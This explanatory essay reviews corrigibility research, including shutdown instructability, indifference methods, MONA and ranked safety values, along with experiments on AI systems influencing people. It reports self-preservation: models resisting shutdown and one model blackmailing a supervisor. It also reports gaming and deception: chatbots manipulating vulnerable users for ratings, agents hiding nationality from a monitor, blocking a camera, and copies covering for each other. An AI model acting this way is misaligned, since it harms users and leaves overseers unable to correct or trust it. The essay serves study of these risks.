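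3. *Caution.* Shutting the agent down would not leave her below the neutral level on average: E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0.

A vigilant person may request shutdown more often than necessary. Vigilance depends on the person as well as the agent, so the same agent may be instructable with one overseer but not another.

Caution rules out cases where an agent keeps running by making it worse for the overseer to stop it. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's equipment, so that the overseer loses 20 units of utility if she lets it run and 50 if she stops it. A vigilant overseer would let it run, so the agent would never have to disobey her.

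### What the conditions guarantee

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent never leaves the person below the neutral level on average. Whenever she can expect carrying on to be worse than shutdown, she requests a shutdown and gets one. In every other case, carrying on is at least as good for her as shutdown. So

E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0,

where the last step is the caution condition.

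They also prove a result about control, using an idea from the AI researcher Alexander Turner. An agent is *non-obstructive* if the person would do at least as well with it as with a shutdown, even if she had different values and acted on them. An agent is obedient and keeps her vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in her values and behaviour that preserves her vigilance. If the agent would disobey even one possible request, or let her vigilance lapse in even one situation, she would be better off without it under some values she might have held. The definition therefore requires probabilities of exactly 1, which makes it very hard to satisfy.

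An agent can benefit someone without leaving her in control. The chatbot could manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then do the opposite of what she asks. It would run exactly when the conversation was good for her, so it would average 0.5, the same as the obedient chatbot. But if she cared only about being obeyed, running would be worth 1 when she hadn't asked it to stop and −1 when she had. The manipulative chatbot would then average −0.5, because it runs only when she has asked it to stop, while the obedient one would still average 0.5.

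### An overseer who can be manipulated

Removing the agent's motive to influence the overseer's request is not enough to meet these conditions. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the overseer is equally likely to want the agent to run or to shut down. If the agent leaves her alone, she asks for what she wants. If it manipulates her, she may fail to request a shutdown she wants. Their printed formulas for her request and utility don't match this description. The table instead uses payoffs that match it and give their reported average of −1/4 for the manipulative policy. Running is worth 3 to her if she wants it and −4 if she doesn't, shutdown is worth 0, and manipulation makes her request depend on a coin toss.

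| What she wants | Coin | Agent leaves her alone | Agent manipulates her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | Heads | Runs: 3 | Runs: 3 |
| Agent runs | Tails | Runs: 3 | Shuts down: 0 |
| Agent shuts down | Heads | Shuts down: 0 | Runs: −4 |
| Agent shuts down | Tails | Shuts down: 0 | Shuts down: 0 |
| Average | | 1.5 | −0.25 |

The agent's normal utility is 1 for running, plus a bonus γ if it has manipulated her. The bonus might arise, for example, because the flattery that clouds her judgement also makes the conversation slightly more engaging. The agent's shutdown utility is 0 if it stops when asked and −1 if it keeps running, so it always obeys.

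An agent with utility indifference chooses its first act by its normal utility given that nobody requests a shutdown, which is 1 + γ if it manipulates her and 1 if it doesn't. An agent with causal indifference adds its normal utility under do(no request) to a weighted shutdown utility under do(request). The second term is 0 for both acts because the agent will obey, so the totals are again 1 + γ and 1. Both agents therefore manipulate her, however small γ is.

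Neither agent gains anything from the change in her request, so both methods work as designed. The agents manipulate her only for γ, and LCDT and POST wouldn't prevent that either. She still benefits from the agent's obedience, because an agent that ignored her and always ran would average −0.5. But she would do better to switch the agent off at the start.

Carey and Everitt prove that both kinds of indifference can lead to instructable behaviour. Their proofs assume that an agent with no interest in changing the human's request will leave her vigilant, and that assumption fails here.

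Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, fails in another of their examples. A person wants one of three things. Manipulating her raises the payoff she shares with the agent but also scrambles her answer when the agent asks what she wants. The agent manipulates her and decodes her answer using its beliefs about how manipulation changes her answers. If those beliefs are wrong, the agent never does what she wants. An agent that left her alone and followed her answer would be worth 2/3 to her, however manipulation would have scrambled her answer.

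### Making her control something to protect

The alternative is to give the agent a positive reason to keep the person in control. Carey and Everitt propose an agent that maximises its ordinary utility under constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. In the counterexample, it would have to leave the overseer alone however large γ was. It would also have to repair a broken shutdown button and make its machines stop on command, because otherwise a shutdown request might fail.

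Such an agent often has a reason to influence her by informing her. Suppose running is worth 3 to the overseer on an ordinary day and −40 on a day when customer data is leaking, which happens on 10% of days. Shutdown is always worth 0. If the agent never reports leaks, running is worth

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 40 = −1.3

on average, so a vigilant overseer has to shut it down every day. If it reports every leak, she can let it run on the other days, for an average of 2.7. An agent that gains from running therefore does better by telling her.

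However, the constraints don't always require a warning. If leaks happen on only 5% of days, letting the agent run is worth 0.85 on average even without reports. An overseer who lets it run then counts as vigilant, because vigilance depends on what she knows. Reporting the leaks would raise her average to 2.85, but an agent that kept quiet would break none of the conditions. Designers who want to require a warning need to protect her *informed* control, which is a stronger requirement.

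Max Harms's *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024) goes further by making corrigibility the agent's only ultimate goal. The agent aims to help the person in charge understand and correct it, and does ordinary work only because she wants it done. With no other goal, it has nothing like γ to weigh against her control. It has a reason to warn her, repair the button and point out its own flaws, including any failure of training to give it the intended goal. The plan's weakness is that it depends so much on the agent's concept of what it means for her to be in control. If the agent has learned that concept wrongly, it has no independent concern for her that might limit the damage.

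### Five ranked values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the ordinary task as a goal but ranks it below four safety values:

1. Wait for permission. The agent scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or shutting itself down.
2. Leave the off switch's chance of working unchanged.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid acts that close off future options.
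5. Do the task.

The agent adds up its scores with weights that enforce the ranking. For example, a lie lowers its total by more than the two lowest values together could raise it. Nayebi proves that in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the agent see different things, an agent following any optimal policy waits, preserves access to the switch and tells the truth. This holds even if the person is not fully rational. If training teaches the values imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the error. With three safety margins of 10 each and a combined error of 0.1, that chance is at most 3%.

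The definitions protect less than they appear to in the list. An agent that says nothing while data leaks has told no lies, so it gets the maximum score for truthfulness, as does one that gives a selective report made up of true statements. The second value penalises any change in the switch's chance of working, including an improvement. Raising that chance from 50% to 100% incurs the same penalty as lowering it to 0, so the formula discourages the repairs that Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to make.

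Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, and vice versa. His proof that his own design benefits the person assumes that she is vigilant, which is the condition an agent can most easily undermine by keeping quiet.

For longer interactions, Nayebi adds a "control meter" that runs from 0, for full human control, to 1. Each act moves the meter up by an amount that the designers assign to it, plus some noise, and a corrigible agent may not raise it by more than doing nothing would. If the agent commits no violation in T rounds, the chance that the meter ever passes a level λ is at most

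exp(−λ² / 2T).

This rules out very little. For λ = 0.9, the limit is about 96% over 10 rounds and 99.6% over 100. The true chance might be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show this. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is also weak, because it applies only if even the worst round without a violation is worth as much to the person as the best possible round.

### Who decides what counts as control

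Someone has to decide how to measure each act's effect on people's control, and an agent that keeps this measure low protects control only as that person understands it. Carey and Everitt face a similar problem because they define vigilance and caution by the person's true utility. They acknowledge that designers who knew her utility could build an agent to maximise it and would need her instructions much less. Designers who don't know it would have to approximate the conditions, perhaps by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her, training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or using tools that detect lies. Nobody has yet shown that such methods come close enough to guaranteeing her vigilance.

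Designers also have to decide whose control to protect. Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit users' control because a user might ask for something harmful. They suggest that a system might instead answer to some democratic process, but add that this could also produce inappropriate requests.

A further objection is that an agent charged with protecting a person's control acquires a reason to manage her, as the news app would if its designers penalised any change in its user's tastes. Designers sometimes intend this, as in Carey's example of a recommender system that shields its users from political extremism by suppressing content that other people made to radicalise them. Some users would welcome this, and others would call it censorship.

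The same thing can happen with vigilance. Suppose an overseer wants to spend her evenings with her family instead of reading logs, lowering the chance that she is vigilant from 100% to 95%. An agent that must keep her vigilant has to stop her, and frightening her might be the easiest way. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable agent might manipulate someone into being vigilant, as long as it did enough good elsewhere to make up for the harm. It might also cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Nayebi's agent would not frighten the overseer with lies, but it would have to wait for permission even from someone who had asked not to be consulted.

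One possible remedy is for each instruction to permit only the kind and amount of influence that the task normally involves. If someone asks an agent to teach her philosophy, it could change her mind in the ways that teaching usually does, but it should not choose explanations to push her towards particular views or try to preserve her current ones. Limiting only the amount of influence would be easy to abuse. A propagandist might offer resources to any agent that instilled certain values in its user, and the agent could use all its permitted influence to earn them. The agent could ask the user first, and she might gladly accept some offers, such as an insurer's offer to pay for help to quit smoking. But her consent would depend on how the agent described the offer.

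## What trained AI systems do when influencing people pays

In the overseer example, we know why the agent reassures the overseer because the tables list what it values. Researchers have no such table for a trained system. They see only what it does, and it can change people's minds without gaining anything from the change. To look for a motive, they can vary the payoff and see whether the behaviour changes with it. If a chatbot flatters users who reward flattery and is frank with everyone else, the reward is probably part of the reason. If it flatters everyone regardless, the flattery may still affect them, but nothing suggests that the chatbot flatters them for that purpose. Even behaviour that changes with the payoff may be a habit that training reinforced rather than part of a plan.

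### Learning from people's approval

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) reports early tests of simple learners that could raise their scores by changing their later inputs, as a recommender system does when it changes its users' tastes. Learners trained to maximize only their immediate score sometimes did this when an outer training loop compared many of them and copied the most successful. Moving the learners between environments during training stopped this behavior in these tests.

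Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for similar behaviour in a language model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users played by other language models. Each round of training made approved replies more likely and disapproved replies less likely, and the next round used new conversations. They ran the experiment in four settings.

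| Setting | What wins approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Support for the temptation | Encourage it |
| A booking tool that fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
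| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The chatbot rarely behaved badly before this training, and it could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. It still learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

The third setting is closest to the overseer example because the chatbot's reply changes what the user decides to do, and that decision leads to a better rating later in the conversation. Williams and his co-authors concede that this setting is unrealistic, since the simulated users enjoy the harmful act. In the first and last settings, the chatbot mostly pleases people who have already made up their minds.

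They then changed the first setting so that only some users would reward encouragement. The user descriptions included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sound advice.

A system can gain approval by treating vulnerable users differently. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A system that gives everyone sound advice gets approval 98% of the time, while one that identifies the vulnerable users and encourages only them gets it every time. This behavior is also hard to detect, because someone who checked 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users.

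This is good evidence that the chatbot manipulates people because training rewarded it, since its behaviour varies between users according to what is rewarded. It is less clear whether the chatbot plans to manipulate them. When Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad, some of the reasoning was consistent with strategic manipulation but, most strikingly, the reasoning justified whatever training had rewarded.

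The attempted remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data removed little of the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the trained model to manipulate users more subtly. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

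### Rewarding one step at a time

A filter can remove only the manipulation it detects. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the training reward so that an agent gains nothing by setting up a later success that its overseer wouldn't endorse.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an act credit for all the reward that follows it. At step i, the agent learns to maximise

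E[rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …],

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Under MONA the agent instead maximises

rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval).

The second term is an overseer's estimate of how useful the act will be later. She can look as far ahead as she likes, and may investigate at length or consult a prediction market. But she must not base the score on what the act actually leads to. The agent can therefore carry out long plans if she can see why each step is useful.

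Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning a reward of up to 1 for each. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so trivial and thorough tests both earn 1. The agent's program will pass all the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, trivial tests lead to a total reward of 1 + 1 = 2 and thorough ones to 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the program's reward doesn't count toward the choice of tests, so both kinds are worth 1 and the agent has no reason to prefer trivial ones.

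As with LCDT and utility indifference, removing the motive restrains the agent only weakly. If the overseer scored trivial tests 0.01 higher because they contained fewer mistakes, a MONA agent would write them too, which would make the second step easier as a side effect.

Farquhar and his co-authors prove their main claim in terms of instrumental control incentives. At any step, an ordinary agent has such an incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the present state and rewards, including the overseer's approval. MONA therefore removes the agent's motive to set up a later deception of the overseer, but the agent could still gain by persuading her now that a bad act will turn out well.

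### What MONA did in tests

Farquhar and his co-authors compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier acts, so any difference in behaviour came from counting those later rewards.

The first environment was the test-writing task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. The model was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Across ten runs, ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that earned high reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA earned less reward during training but produced better programs.

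In the second environment, the same model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so an agent could score better by conveying nationality in a way the monitor didn't detect.

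Ordinary training taught the model to covertly convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary highlighted her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when her application listed her as Welsh, but emphasized that she had very little disposable income when only her nationality was changed to English. The monitor rarely objected. Switching the nationality on applications greatly reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained agents but didn't affect that of the MONA agents, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

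The monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality doesn't explain why the ordinary agents hid it. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training. The payoff from better loan decisions does explain why the model conveyed the information at all.

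The third environment was a small map with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The attempt ended if the camera saw a box go in, but an agent that blocked the camera's view could push in both boxes. Blocking the view increased the total reward as long as it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA agents did not. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, agents needed to look a little further ahead to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good results without cheating.

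None of these environments contained a person the agent could influence. The agent gained by making its own later task easier, passing information to its later self, or blocking a sensor. The results show that training can remove a motive to corrupt later evaluation, but they may not carry over to human overseers, who can respond in more ways than a camera can.

### When approval depends on results

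MONA's protection disappears if the overseer scores an act by its results. Farquhar and his co-authors tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the outcome as the approval score. The agent could no longer coordinate with a later version of itself that was still learning, but it soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to take nationality into account.

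An overseer could easily make the same mistake by waiting to see how many customers buy before she judges a sales message. The agent would then learn whatever persuades customers, including methods she would have rejected. If she instead approves the message because she expects it to inform customers, her own judgement limits what the agent learns. Waiting for sales resembles counting actual clicks in a recommender system. Everitt and his co-authors' remedy for that problem is to score posts by predicted preferences, which Farquhar and colleagues identify as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

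### What MONA costs

A MONA agent can learn only plans whose value its overseer can foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that expert players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning that move. Suppose an unfamiliar plan would be worth 10 but the overseer expects it to be worth 2, while she correctly expects a familiar plan to be worth 5. The agent chooses the familiar plan and gets 5 less than it could have. The same caution protects the overseer if the unfamiliar plan would have scored 10 only by fooling the people who measured the result.

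Farquhar and his co-authors developed MONA for systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think it's more sensible to start with better monitoring. They also warn that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the test-writing task, for example, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

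The same limit applies to chatbots trained on user feedback. In two of the settings that Williams and his co-authors used, each conversation consisted of one reply and one rating, so MONA would change nothing. Where the chatbot encouraged a harmful act to get better ratings later, MONA might help if the score came from an overseer who disapproved of the advice. A model trained with MONA could still plan ahead for other reasons. Farquhar and his co-authors mention that other training may give a model a character that pursues plans MONA never rewarded.

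### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

Experiments on shutdown test whether systems already act to keep themselves running. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad examines, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. The model ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it found a way to keep answering problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

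The models had been told to finish the problems but told nothing about shutdown, so their resistance isn't very surprising. Telling them to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when it was also told to comply even if shutdown interrupted its work, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

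In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a re-test from Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) looked for the cause. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro several versions of a similar task, ran each version 1,000 times, and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
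| Told in advance to comply | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 attempts in each. With no failures in 1,000 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

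The figures differ partly because the studies measured different things. The re-test counted a model as non-compliant if it looked through some files before shutting down, whereas Schlatter and his co-authors counted only successful resistance. The wording of the instructions also mattered. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the original researchers' clarified instructions in their own version of the task and found that they worked less well than their own instructions, which told the model exactly which command to run. They didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown the most.

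### What the shutdown results mean

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish their work under conflicting instructions, and that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. Gemini's reasoning supports their conclusion. When it failed to comply after an advance warning, it consistently wrote that it had to complete the task or save its progress. In 89% of those cases, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

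A commenter on the re-test replied that this was the behaviour people had been worried about. An agent that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is treating survival as a means to its goal, and survival is useful for many other goals too. A clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning in one situation, but nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the investigators answered that wanting to stay on for a particular task is different from a general tendency, learned in training, to preserve oneself. He thought the results fit the first and didn't rule out the second. The commenter doubted that the two were different, since an agent could apply the same reasoning to more and more tasks.

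The two sides agree about much of what happened. The systems stopped resisting when carrying on no longer helped with the task, which is good evidence that they had resisted for the sake of the task. Thornley's theorem doesn't require a survival drive either, only a preference for carrying on. The clarified instructions seem to have worked by changing that preference.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but sees little support for the claim that they would do so when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. The test used a single maths task with nothing important at risk, and most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The criticism is fair, but it also limits how reassuring the re-test can be.

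In these experiments the models acted on files and commands, so they showed a motive to avoid shutdown but not one to influence people. Another experiment that Thorstad describes is closer to the overseer example. Claude 4, a model made by Anthropic, had access to fictional emails which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A threat works only by changing what somebody decides, so this influence is hard to explain as a side effect. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had put pressure on a software maintainer. Pressure is also aimed at a person's decision, though one case can't show how often agents use it.

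In University of California research described by Fortune (2026), models also acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people protect one another, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires the model to gain anything for itself. POST would not necessarily prevent this behavior, because it removes an agent's preferences about how long it runs, but not about whether others survive.

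### Which decision theory language models know and follow

An agent that follows EDT or FDT may comply because an overseer has predicted its behavior, but it may also cover for copies of itself. It therefore matters which theory a trained model follows, which may not be the theory it can explain or says it accepts.

Knowledge is the easiest of these to test. DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. According to Epoch AI, 407 of them have objectively correct answers, and guessing would get 40% of those right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, one of the newest models tested, got 98% right. The model evidently knows what the theories imply, but this score doesn't show which theory it would act on.

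The other 130 questions ask what a model thinks one ought to do. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably, as earlier research had also found. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT. EDT and FDT also both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so a model that agrees with EDT's answer there may do so for FDT's reasons.

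Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested what models choose in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and recorded ten choices at each level.

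| Models | What they chose as similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80%, in seven choices out of ten, and never at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

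When nobody mentioned similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The change in six of the models is what we'd expect from agents that treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's. GPT-5.4 mini behaved more like a CDT agent, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't control.

The models also seem to have cooperated mainly for their own benefit. In their written reasoning, they regularly cited their own payoff and hardly ever the welfare of both players. At high similarity, up to 96% of the responses included the argument that players who reason alike will choose alike.

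What an EDT agent should do depends on how a dissimilar player would choose, which a similarity score doesn't specify. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and one who cooperates alone gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating yields an average of 3s and defecting yields s + 5(1 − s), so the agent cooperates when s exceeds about 71%. If the other player copies the agent with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating yields an average of 3s and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates when s exceeds about 33%. The models' responses usually relied on the second assumption, though a few relied on the first.

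Some behaviour is hard to attribute to any decision theory. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same score as a measure of difference. Cooperation was also harder to achieve with more than two players.

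These games involved only AI systems, with no human overseer to predict or deceive, but the results still matter to an overseer who uses copies of a model to check one another. In the earlier example of two copies that could report each other's misconduct, an EDT agent keeps quiet if it expects the other to make the same choice more than 55% of the time. Kundu and colleagues didn't test that situation, but several of their models cooperated fully at similarity scores that two copies would easily exceed.

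### How well AI systems change people's minds

Studies of persuasion use real people, but they usually measure effects, not motives. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

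The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. Coached experts could match an AI system limited to human typing speed and message length.

This agrees with earlier findings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a review and study from March 2026, cites large experiments in which the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more for persuasion than the model's size or how far it tailored them to the reader. But another study found that messages adapted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. If persuasion depends mostly on facts, a rule against lying would leave an AI system with much of its persuasive power, because it could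 still choose which facts to supply.

An AI system can also change decisions by how it frames a question. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending after talking to a chatbot. People whose chatbot framed the issue in terms of particular values made significantly different choices from people whose chatbot was neutral. Some people whose own values clashed with the frame became more attached to their original preference.

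Researchers in these studies set the systems up to persuade or to use a certain frame, so the results can't show that a system would try to change someone's mind for its own ends. They do bear on what an agent with such a motive would do. In the overseer example, the agent values continuing to run 6 more than shutdown and loses 0.5 by reassuring the overseer. It therefore reassures her only if that lowers the chance that she presses the button by more than 0.5/6, or about 8 percentage points. An agent that could lower the chance by only 5 points wouldn't reassure her, but it would start to if it became persuasive enough to lower it by 10, even with the same values.
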